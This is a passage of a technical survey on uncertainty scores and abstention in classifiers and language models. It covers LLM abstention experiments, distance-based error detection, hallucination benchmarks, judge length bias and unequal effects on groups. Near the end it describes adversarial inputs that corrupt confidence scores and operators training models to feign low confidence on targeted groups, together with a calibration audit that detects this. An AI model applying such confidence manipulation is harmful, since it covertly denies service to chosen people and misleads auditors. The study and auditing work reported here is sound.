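Kumaran and colleagues studied the same decision in larger models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen 80B. They converted 1,000 factual questions to four-option multiple choice and measured each model's confidence as it answered them. They then added a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o chose it on 56.6% of questions. Its earlier confidence predicted when it abstained, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or topic. At a calibrated confidence of 77%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer.

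This selection raised accuracy only from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on the 43.4% that GPT-4o answered. On a separate calibration set, its letter probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90. If that figure holds for the main questions, an external threshold on these probabilities would have given at least 81% accuracy at the same coverage. Some of the difference may come from changed answers, since the highest-rated of the four options changed in 18% of cases once GPT-4o could abstain.

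To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's internal activity while it processed 500 questions. They took the average activity on 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average on 25 low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted the resulting vector in the model's middle layers. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real options, and 26% to a change in how the model acts on a given level of confidence.

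This is good evidence that the vector controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and that of abstaining, so the vector may partly encode a preference for answering. The 67% share has a related weakness, because the measured shift includes the probability of the abstention option, which largely determines whether the model abstains. Gemma's calibrated confidence also predicted correctness poorly (AUROC 0.62), so abstention that follows it closely would still miss many errors.

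In the last part of the study, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Unlike in Moon's experiment, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't apply it as instructed. With a threshold of 46%, GPT-4o abstained half the time when its calibrated confidence was 80%. Wording also mattered, as it did in Moon's experiment. Gemma hardly responded to the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that produced the most abstention at the 100% threshold.

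### Access to token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can read its letter probabilities directly. With a hosted model, the method depends on what the provider's interface returns. OpenAI's interface gave Plaut and colleagues probabilities but no logits for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, so the first table has gaps. Kumaran and colleagues obtained log-probabilities for GPT-4o from OpenAI, and for the DeepSeek and Qwen models from the hosting company Together.ai. For DeepSeek they had to sample answers at random, because they could not get log-probabilities when the model always chose its most probable token. Newer models may not offer the same access.

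Without token probabilities, a developer can ask a model the same question many times and use the share of responses that choose the most common letter as its confidence. With 20 responses, the estimate for a letter with a probability of 0.9 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the top letters on two questions have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, all 20 responses will usually agree on both questions, so the shares can't rank the most confident answers. With a reasoning model, however, each response contains new reasoning, so repeated sampling can reveal disagreement that doesn't show up in the letter probability after a single chain of reasoning.

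## Language models writing free-form answers: distance, probability and sampling compared

When a language model writes a free-form answer, a system can score its uncertainty by using the probability of the words in the answer, sampling more answers and measuring how much they differ, or measuring how far the answer's embeddings lie from those of known examples. It cannot compare probabilities across a short list of options, because the model isn't given one. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) is a software framework that collects many such scores for text generation. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) used it to compare the scores in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*.

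Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) report in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* that the benchmark's distance scores did much worse than trivial baselines at selective generation. This seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' experiments, in which distance helped a summarizer and a translator withhold poor outputs.

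### Why distance failed

Vazhentsev and colleagues saw the same failure in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, two open models from 2024. They averaged the embeddings of an answer's tokens and computed the Mahalanobis distance, the relative distance and a variant less sensitive to outliers. On most datasets PRR was close to zero or negative, so rejecting answers by distance was about as good as rejecting them at random, or worse. The distances were informative only on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and even there they did not beat sequence probability.

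One likely cause is that a distance score needs a sample of inputs the model handles well, but the text used to train a general language model is enormous and usually secret. Even an engineer who had that text could not assume that the model answers well on everything similar to it.

Averaging the embeddings also discards information. Suppose, in one dimension, that the reference examples have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that a two-token answer has embeddings 3 and −3. Both tokens are unusual, with a squared distance of 9 each, but their average is 0, so the averaged embedding has a distance of 0. In general, for a fixed Gaussian,

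average of the token distances = distance of the averaged embedding + spread of the tokens around their own average

and a score based on the averaged embedding loses the last term.

The choice of layer is a third possible explanation, though at most a partial one. Some earlier studies had found more information about truthfulness in a model's middle layers than in its last one, but when Vazhentsev and colleagues tried every layer, averaged embeddings usually worked best in the last.

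The results also depend on the design of the test. Most of the benefit in Ren and colleagues' experiments came from telling good sources from bad ones in a mixed test set. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured PRR on each dataset separately, so there were no sources to tell apart. Agnimo and colleagues suggest a more basic problem, which is that false answers come from the same model as true ones and may not look unusual in embedding space.

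### Measuring distance token by token

Vazhentsev and colleagues' repair starts from a set of training prompts, the model's answers to them, and a grade for each answer. They split this set in two and proceed as follows:

1. In the first part, keep only the tokens of good answers. On five datasets a good answer had to match the reference exactly. On the other six it needed more than 0.3 on AlignScore, a trained model's estimate of how well one text supports another.
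2. For each layer, fit a Gaussian to the embeddings of the tokens they kept.
3. For each answer in the second part, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of every token at every layer, then average over the tokens. This gives one number per layer. For relative distance, the background Gaussian comes from the model's outputs on another dataset.
4. Reduce these numbers to ten by principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which they vary. The distances at different layers can be highly correlated, and a regression on all of them would overfit.
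5. Train a linear regression to predict the grade from the ten numbers and the sequence probability.
6. Fit the Gaussians again on the good answers from both parts.

Fitting the Gaussians to good answers captures how the model's embeddings look when it answers well, without needing its original training data. On medical questions and on TruthfulQA, restricting the fit to good answers raised PRR by 0.2 to 0.3. Token distances beat averaged embeddings on every dataset except SAMSum, where all the methods performed similarly. Token distances mostly worked best in the middle layers.

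Steps 1 and 5 both require graded answers, so this is a supervised method, like Kamath and colleagues' calibrator.

### Results on eleven datasets

The table compares the regression that uses relative distance with sequence probability and SAR, the sampling method with the best average rank on both models. SAR gives more weight to tokens whose removal would change an answer's meaning, and it counts an answer as more certain if other sampled answers resemble it. The figures are PRR, where quality is measured by accuracy for GSM8K and MMLU and by AlignScore for the rest.

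| Dataset | Llama: sequence probability | Llama: SAR | Llama: regression | Gemma: sequence probability | Gemma: SAR | Gemma: regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | −0.13 | 0.04 | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Dialogue summaries (SAMSum) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| News summaries (CNN and Daily Mail) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
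| Biomedical research questions (PubMedQA) | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.20 | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Medical questions (MedQUAD) | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.58 | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Questions in a conversation about a text (CoQA) | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
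| GSM8K | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| MMLU | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The regression beat sequence probability on eight of the eleven datasets for each model. Its advantage was largest where answers are long, as in the medical questions, and almost absent on CoQA, SciQ and TriviaQA, where answers are a few words. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, ranked below SAR on average for both models. The sampling methods, which used five answers per prompt, added 315% to 700% to the computation, compared with 5% to 8% for the distance methods.

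The regression was trained on graded examples from each dataset, though, while sequence probability and SAR use none. A fairer comparison is with SAPLMA, an earlier supervised method that trains a small neural network on the embedding from one middle layer. SAPLMA's average PRR over the eleven datasets was 0.31 for Llama and 0.37 for Gemma, compared with 0.35 and 0.37 for the regression on distances alone. Distances are therefore about as good a source of features as SAPLMA, and most of the regression's lead in the table comes from adding sequence probability. Vazhentsev and colleagues do not report how SAPLMA would perform with the same addition.

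Combining distance with sequence probability did not always help. On MMLU with Llama, PRR was 0.50 for distance alone, 0.41 for sequence probability alone and 0.82 for both together. But on MMLU with Gemma, when the regression used plain instead of relative distance, PRR was 0.66 for distance alone, 0.78 for sequence probability alone and only 0.32 for both together.

An answer may also mix true and false statements, so Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the method on individual claims in texts by Mistral 7B. The strongest existing score was claim-conditioned probability. For each token, it takes the likely alternatives that would either keep or contradict the meaning, and computes the share of their probability that belongs to those that keep it. Its AUROC for detecting false claims was 0.716, compared with 0.647 for distance alone and 0.750 for a hybrid of the two.

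### Without examples from the same dataset

Developers often have no graded answers for the kind of inputs their system will receive in use. To simulate this, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the regression on 400 examples from every dataset but one and tested it on that one. They also tested a version of HUQ that combines sequence probability with the regression on distances alone. The figures are again PRR, for Llama only.

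| Dataset | Sequence probability | SAR | Regression, same dataset | Regression, other datasets | HUQ, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| MedQUAD | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| SciQ | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| MMLU | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The regression scored below sequence probability on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. SAPLMA did worse, with a PRR of at most 0.13 on any of the five datasets. HUQ had the best average rank, but on three datasets its PRR was within about 0.01 of sequence probability's, which suggests that it mostly relied on that score. HUQ is therefore a safe choice when no suitable examples exist, though not much better than sequence probability alone.

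MMLU is the exception. Vazhentsev and colleagues take this result as a sign of broad generalization, since the training data contained summaries and free-form answers but no multiple-choice questions. Oddly, HUQ did better on MMLU when trained on other datasets than when trained on MMLU itself (0.77 against 0.61), so that single figure should be treated with caution.

### Forty-six scores on four tasks

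Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 scores by how well they detect hallucinations, meaning statements without support in the evidence the model should rely on. Three of their tasks used a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to judge the answers:

- PreciseWikiQA has short factual questions based on Wikipedia, which the model answers from memory.
- LongWiki asks for long answers, which the judge splits into claims and checks against Wikipedia.
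- NonExistentRefusal asks about invented things, and the model is wrong if it fails to reject the premise.

In the fourth, RAGTruth, the model writes its response from text or data it is given, and human annotators marked every passage of the response that the source does not support. A response with any such passage counts as an error.

The table shows AUROC averaged over Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. Sampling agreement is the average degree to which ten sampled answers imply one another. The attention score comes from each token's attention weight on itself in a middle layer.

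| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Attention score | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
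| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Perplexity and distance combined | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

No score did well on all four tasks. Sampling agreement was among the best on both Wikipedia tasks but worse than guessing on the other two. Claim-conditioned probability was the most consistent of the strong scores, but its RAGTruth average combines an AUROC of 0.76 for Mistral with much lower values for the Llama models.

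The ranking of the scores depended more on the task than on the model. When Agnimo and colleagues kept the model and changed the task, the average Kendall's tau between two rankings was about 0.1, which means about 55% of pairs of scores kept their order, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. When they kept the task and changed the model, tau was 0.71 on LongWiki and 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, but about 0.3 on the other two tasks. If a score performs best on question answering, there is therefore little reason to expect it to perform best on summaries.

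Only the bottom of the ranking was fairly stable. Plain and relative distance were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. On RAGTruth, distance was so far below 0.5 that reversing its sign would have given 0.73, above all 46 scores. Answer length may explain this. Averages over fewer tokens vary more, so short answers tend to lie further from the mean, and short answers on RAGTruth contained fewer errors.

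The combined score, which averages the percentiles of perplexity and distance, matched perplexity on all four tasks, so distance seems to have had almost no influence on how the answers were ranked. This would happen if nearly every test answer lay further from the mean than the training answers did, because those test answers would all get the same top percentile for distance. Agnimo and colleagues fitted each Gaussian to 1,000 training examples, while the embeddings of these models have more than 4,000 dimensions. A Gaussian fitted to so few examples follows them too closely and makes new answers look distant. The results therefore provide little evidence about distance with enough data, or about the token-level method, which Agnimo and colleagues did not test.

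The models are a more serious limit, because all three date from 2023 and have at most 13 billion parameters. Agnimo and colleagues needed open models, and RAGTruth's human labels belong to a fixed set of responses from a few models, so they had little choice. On PreciseWikiQA, between 86% and 93% of the answers they evaluated were wrong, and Llama 2 7B accepted the false premise in 96% of the questions about invented things. No threshold could make such a model useful on these tasks. Plaut and colleagues found that more accurate chat models also ranked their multiple-choice errors better, so stronger models may give better figures here too, but this comparison cannot confirm it. Vazhentsev and colleagues used newer models, but also small ones, because they lacked the computing power to test larger ones.

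### What a count of tokens can detect

On RAGTruth, counting the tokens in a response did as well as the best of the 46 scores on average. For Llama 2 13B, it beat all of them, with an AUROC of 0.75. Longer responses contained more errors. Among Llama 2 13B's responses, the share with an error rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

This helps explain why sequence probability did so much better than perplexity on RAGTruth (0.64 against 0.44), since the two differ only in the adjustment for length. To separate length from confidence, Agnimo and colleagues divided the responses into fifths by length and compared those within each fifth. Sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.75 for Mistral, but it was close to chance or below for both Llama models, so its apparent success on the Llama responses came largely from differences in length.

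An answer's token count can serve as a score if long answers are more often wrong, and it takes little compute. It fails when answers hardly vary in length. On LongWiki, more than 99% of Llama 2 13B's answers reached the 256-token limit, and the count was no better than guessing.

### When the judge is biased by length

Length causes a different problem when an automatic judge decides which answers are right and its mistakes depend on answer length. An uncertainty score that also depends on length then gets credit for predicting the judge's mistakes. Santilli and colleagues warned in 2025 that response length can confound comparisons between uncertainty scores.

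Suppose the reference answer to a question is "William Shakespeare" and the judge measures word overlap. The answer "The play was written by William Shakespeare around 1600" is right, but only two of its nine words are in the reference. Its score on the usual overlap measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.36, so a judge with a cutoff of 0.5 marks it wrong. Its sequence probability is probably also low, simply because it has more words.

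Suppose there are 50 short and 50 long answers, with 10 real errors in each group. Length is unrelated to correctness, so a score that only counts tokens has an AUROC of 0.5. If the judge wrongly rejects half of the 40 correct long answers, it reports 10 errors among the short answers and 30 among the long ones. Measured against these labels, the token count has an AUROC of 0.71. If the judge had instead wrongly rejected 10 correct answers in each group, the AUROC would have stayed at 0.5. A judge's mistakes therefore distort the comparison more when they correlate with a score than when they are random.

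Vazhentsev and colleagues' results for Gemma show how much can depend on the grading metric. They graded the same medical answers with AlignScore and with ROUGE-L, which measures the length of the longest word sequence an answer shares with the reference. The table gives PRR.

| Dataset | Sequence probability, ROUGE-L | Perplexity, ROUGE-L | Sequence probability, AlignScore | Perplexity, AlignScore |
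|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | −0.53 | 0.56 | −0.21 | 0.20 |
| MedQUAD | −0.39 | 0.76 | −0.07 | 0.32 |

When ROUGE-L grades the answers on MedQUAD, perplexity is excellent at detecting errors and sequence probability is much worse than random. The log of perplexity is the negative log of the sequence probability divided by the answer's length. Since the two scores differ only in how they treat length, longer answers must have received better ROUGE-L grades. This may be because a short answer can share few words with a long reference even when it is correct. Grading with AlignScore instead shrinks the gap between the two scores to about a third of its size. Only people reading the answers could establish which grades are more accurate.

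The grade in LongWiki also favours longer answers, because it combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims out of a quota of 32. An answer with ten supported claims and no false ones gets 0.476, which counts as an error at the cutoff of 0.5. For Llama 2 13B, 1,262 of 1,999 answers would be errors if only the share of supported claims mattered, and 1,879 if only their number did. The scores ranked almost the same either way (rank correlation 0.96), perhaps because this model's answers were almost all the same length.

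Agnimo and colleagues also replaced the Llama judge with Qwen2.5-72B. The scores ranked similarly under both judges, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.995, although the judges agreed on only 72% of Mistral's LongWiki answers. The researchers point out that this tests whether the comparison depends on the judge, not whether the labels are correct. Two judges that are both biased towards long answers would give the same skewed ranking.

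## Unequal effects on groups and deliberate manipulation of confidence

A threshold can lower a system's overall error rate and still make its answers worse for one group. Suppose a classifier labels 100 cases, ten of them from a small group. It gets six of those ten right and 81 of the other 90. The threshold keeps the four most confident answers for the group, two of which are right, and 60 of the other answers, 58 of which are right. Overall accuracy rises from 87% to 94%, but the group's accuracy falls from 60% to 50%. The system also answers only 40% of the group's cases, compared with 67% of the rest. An AUROC or AURC calculated over all 100 answers would show neither problem.

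Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real classifiers. In each of their five datasets, some attribute usually correlates with the label, so the classifier learns to rely on that attribute and does badly on the group where that correlation doesn't hold.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading attribute | Accuracy of the worst group as coverage falls |
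|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, photographs | Blond hair or not | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds, photographs | Water bird or land bird | Background | Rises and falls |
| CheXpert-device, chest X-rays | Fluid around the lung | Medical support device | Rises and falls |
| CivilComments, online comments | Toxic or not | Mention of Christianity | Rises and falls |
| MultiNLI, pairs of sentences | Whether one implies the other | Negation words | Rises slowly |

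Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On CelebA, the classifier did worst on blond men, who appear in only 1,387 of 162,770 training photographs, and the more confident it was about them, the more often it was wrong. On MultiNLI, halving the coverage raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. The X-ray result is the most worrying because the classifier does worst on patients who have fluid around the lung but no device. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so patients without a device may not have a diagnosis yet.

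Jones and colleagues chose datasets on which classifiers were known to take such shortcuts. They also selected the X-rays so that fluid and device were either both present or both absent in 90% of training examples. Their results therefore show what can happen when a classifier relies on a shortcut, but not how common the problem is in practice.

### Margins within each group

Jones and colleagues explain the results by the margin of each answer, which they define as its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. For two classes, their confidence is half the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the MSP. This is 0 at p = 0.5 and ranks answers in the same order as MSP. A threshold τ keeps right answers with a margin of at least τ and wrong ones with a margin of at most −τ, so

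accuracy at threshold τ = P(margin ≥ τ) / (P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ))

Suppose the margins in each of two groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A group with a mean margin of 0.5 has an accuracy of 69% without a threshold and 82% with a threshold of 1. For a group with a mean of −0.5, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, raising the threshold increases a group's accuracy if the classifier is right on at least half of its members, and lowers it otherwise. This fits the results on CelebA, where the classifier was wrong about most blond men.

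The theorem does not cover the group in the opening example, whose accuracy started at 60% but fell. The group's margins must lie outside that family, because too many of its errors have high confidence. The worst groups in Waterbirds and the X-rays also had accuracies above 50% and margins skewed towards confident errors. Jones and colleagues leave open exactly which distributions make accuracy rise and then fall.

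Even when a threshold improves a group's accuracy, other groups may gain more. Jones and colleagues compare real classifiers with an imaginary system that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, without regard to group. In the opening example, the threshold kept 60 of 87 right answers and 4 of 13 wrong ones. A random choice would keep an average of 4.1 of the group's six right answers and 1.2 of its four wrong ones, for an accuracy of 77% instead of 50%. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the random system on their worst groups, whether the score was softmax confidence or Monte Carlo dropout.

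Selective prediction can fall short of the standard and still narrow the gap between groups. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed margins with means of 0.5 and 1.5. A threshold of 1 raises their accuracies from 69% and 93% to 82% and 99%, so the gap shrinks from 24 to 17 points. The random choice would have given 88% and 98%, a gap of 10 points. Whether abstention "magnifies" a disparity therefore depends partly on the measure. On MultiNLI, though, the gap between the two worst groups did grow, from 12 to 20 points.

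### Remedies and newer tests

Abstaining is more likely to affect groups unequally when accuracy without a threshold differs widely between them, so Jones and colleagues tried to close those gaps in training. They used group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the average loss of whichever group has the highest. With the resulting classifiers, abstaining improved the worst group's accuracy on all five datasets. The improvement roughly matched the random standard, with small shortfalls on Waterbirds and the X-rays. The method needs group labels for the training data, which developers often lack.

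Abstention can also make a system fairer. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Schreuder and Chzhen that a classifier cannot always meet certain fairness criteria if it must answer every input. It also cites a 2024 method by Yin and colleagues that balances abstentions across groups, but warns that such methods usually check only broad groups and can miss disparities within them.

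A simpler remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) suggests this for systems that predict whether students will answer questions correctly. At 80% coverage, the abstention rate was 19–22% for each gender group, but it was 15–18% for students in Years 5–8 and 22–29% for those in Years 9–11. This difference may be justified if older students' answers are harder to predict. Separate thresholds could equalize coverage, but in the opening example, half of the group's four most confident answers would still be wrong.

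The choice of score matters too. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested two versions of CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP. They compared two confidence scores, the difference between the two highest logits and the maximum logit, using one threshold for all groups. The table shows results for OpenAI's CLIP at a target coverage of 80%. The coverage gap is overall coverage minus coverage for the group the model answers least often. The groups are combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds, and six kinds of setting in NICO++, a collection of photographs in 60 categories.

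| Dataset | Score | Coverage gap | Error rate, worst group | Error rate, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Logit gap | 13.3 points | 28.1% | 9.8% |
| Waterbirds | Maximum logit | 4.2 points | 26.1% | 12.2% |
| NICO++ | Logit gap | 6.1 points | 11.3% | 6.6% |
| NICO++ | Maximum logit | 6.4 points | 16.7% | 10.9% |

To see why the scores differ, write z₁ and z₂ for the two highest logits:

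z₁ = ½ (z₁ + z₂) + ½ (z₁ − z₂)

The maximum logit therefore depends on both the gap between the two logits and their average. On Waterbirds, the gap was more informative about the group than the average was. Sahoo and colleagues checked this by pasting the same birds onto new backgrounds. Switching between land and water changed the gap 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type.

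A random score has no coverage gap, so a smaller gap alone doesn't make a score better. Sahoo and colleagues therefore mixed the logit gap with increasing amounts of random noise and compared the result with the maximum logit. On Waterbirds, the maximum logit made fewer errors than the noisy score at the same coverage gap. On NICO++, with OpenAI's CLIP, the noisy score did at least as well as the maximum logit on both errors and coverage gap at some noise level. The groups in these datasets are backgrounds and settings, so the results are not evidence of fairness or unfairness to people.

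In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) analyse selective prediction under British discrimination law. If a lender has less data on some groups, a system that withholds uncertain predictions will send members of those groups to manual review more often, where decisions take longer and vary between loan officers. Sargeant and colleagues argue that showing the loan officer every prediction, with a warning on uncertain ones, is legally safer under the Equality Act 2010. Their cases are hypothetical, and they leave open whether warnings lead to better decisions. Earlier studies they cite found that people often follow a model's recommendation even when it is wrong.

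### Inputs that mislead the confidence score

These unequal effects can arise unintentionally, but someone may also manipulate confidence on purpose. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) showed that tiny changes to images can lower a classifier's confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones without changing the predicted labels. The table gives AURC on ImageNet for an attacker who cannot see inside the classifier.

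| Score and network | Accuracy | AURC before | AURC after | AURC of a random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 0.070 | 0.457 | 0.240 |
| MSP, MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 0.090 | 0.318 | 0.282 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks | 77.6% | 0.064 | 0.381 | 0.224 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, MobileNetV2 | 71.8% | 0.095 | 0.275 | 0.282 |

After the attack, dropout ranked answers about as well as a random order, and the other scores did worse than random. An attacker who knew the network could do more damage. For EfficientNet-B0, AURC rose to 0.553, close to the 0.558 that would result from ranking every wrong answer above every right one. Nearly all of the most confident fifth of the network's answers were wrong. SelectiveNet's learned reject score was also vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, the error rate among the answers it accepted rose from 0.7% to 8.3% at the same coverage.

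Monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the attack. A certified threshold would not help either, because altering the images is a form of distribution shift. Mahalanobis distance detected adversarial images in Lee and colleagues' tests, but those attacks aimed to change the label. An important limit on the attack is that the attacker has to know, or guess well, which answers are right.

Later work found similar weaknesses in language models. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that altered questions can change a model's stated confidence even when its answer stays the same, although confidence fell more when the answer changed. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) tests seven confidence scores from inside the model, using four models that write answers about images and three benchmarks. In 83 of the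 84 combinations, an attacker who knew which answers were right could make the score worse than guessing without changing the answer's text.

### An operator that makes its model look unsure

The company that runs a system can manipulate confidence too. Rabanser and Papernot warn that institutions may use uncertainty as an excuse to abstain on people they would rather not serve. For example, a lender could label certain applicants' cases "uncertain" instead of openly rejecting them, then put them through a review so long that many give up.

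Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Confidential Guardian* that this is feasible. They trained models to output low confidence on chosen inputs while still predicting the right label about as often as before. The work is also a chapter of Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*. The last column of the table gives the gap between confidence and accuracy in the bin where the targeted inputs end up.

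| Task | Targeted inputs | Share of data | Accuracy on them | Expected calibration error | Error in the targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group from a face | White men | 22.9% | 61.7% → 61.8% | 0.067 → 0.173 | 0.329 |
| Loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores who want a home improvement loan | 2.2% | 93.6% → 93.7% | 0.009 → 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 76.3% → 76.3% | 0.011 → 0.023 | 0.092 |
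| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | Willow trees | 1.0% | 92.0% → 92.2% | 0.066 → 0.182 | 0.585 |

An auditor could detect the manipulation by checking the model's calibration, but not its accuracy, because the model is right far more often on the targeted inputs than its confidence implies.

The CIFAR-100 figures need another explanation, however, because moving 1% of the answers to different bins can change expected calibration error by at most 0.02, and the reported increase is 0.116. Unless the figures contain a mistake, the extra training must also have changed the model's confidence on many images outside the targeted group.

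### A calibration audit that keeps the model secret

An outside auditor could check calibration easily with a copy of the model, but companies rarely want to hand one over. Rabanser and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else. The audit works as follows:

1. The auditor supplies labelled reference examples and sets a tolerance.
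2. The operator commits to a model, which fixes its parameters without revealing them.
3. The operator runs the model on the examples and proves that the resulting probabilities really came from it.
4. The operator sorts the answers into bins by confidence and proves whether the gap between confidence and accuracy is within the tolerance in every bin.

The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

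Checking each bin helps when the targeted group is small. Suppose the reference data contain 1,000 loan applicants, and the model assigns a confidence of 0.6 to 20 targeted applicants but is right about 19 of them. If nobody else is in that bin, the gap between its accuracy and confidence is 0.35, but this adds only 0.007 to the expected calibration error. But the gap shrinks if the bin also contains ordinary uncertain cases. With 80 other applicants at 0.6, of whom the model is right about 48, the bin's accuracy is 67% and its gap is 0.07.

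A passing result applies only to the kinds of people represented in the reference data. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted inputs from this data, the manipulation became much harder to detect.

A fail does not prove bad intent, since models can also be miscalibrated without manipulation. This makes the tolerance hard to choose. Rabanser and colleagues mention 0.01 to 0.03 as a possible range for expected calibration error. The manipulated loan and income models, at 0.029 and 0.023, would pass with a tolerance of 0.03. Testing each bin against 0.03 would catch both, but it would also fail the two image models before any manipulation, because their expected calibration error was above 0.06 and the worst bin is at least as bad as the average.

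Computing time limits the audit to fairly small models for now. For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per example on a laptop, or about an hour for the 9,000 reference examples. For the face model, Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds per example, or about 18 days for 4,741 faces.

Passing the audit also does not show that the system treats groups equally. If a lender has little data on some group, its model may be unsure about most of the group's members and still be perfectly calibrated. The model's abstentions would then pass the audit as genuine, even though they create the same unequal access to automated decisions that concerns Sargeant and colleagues.
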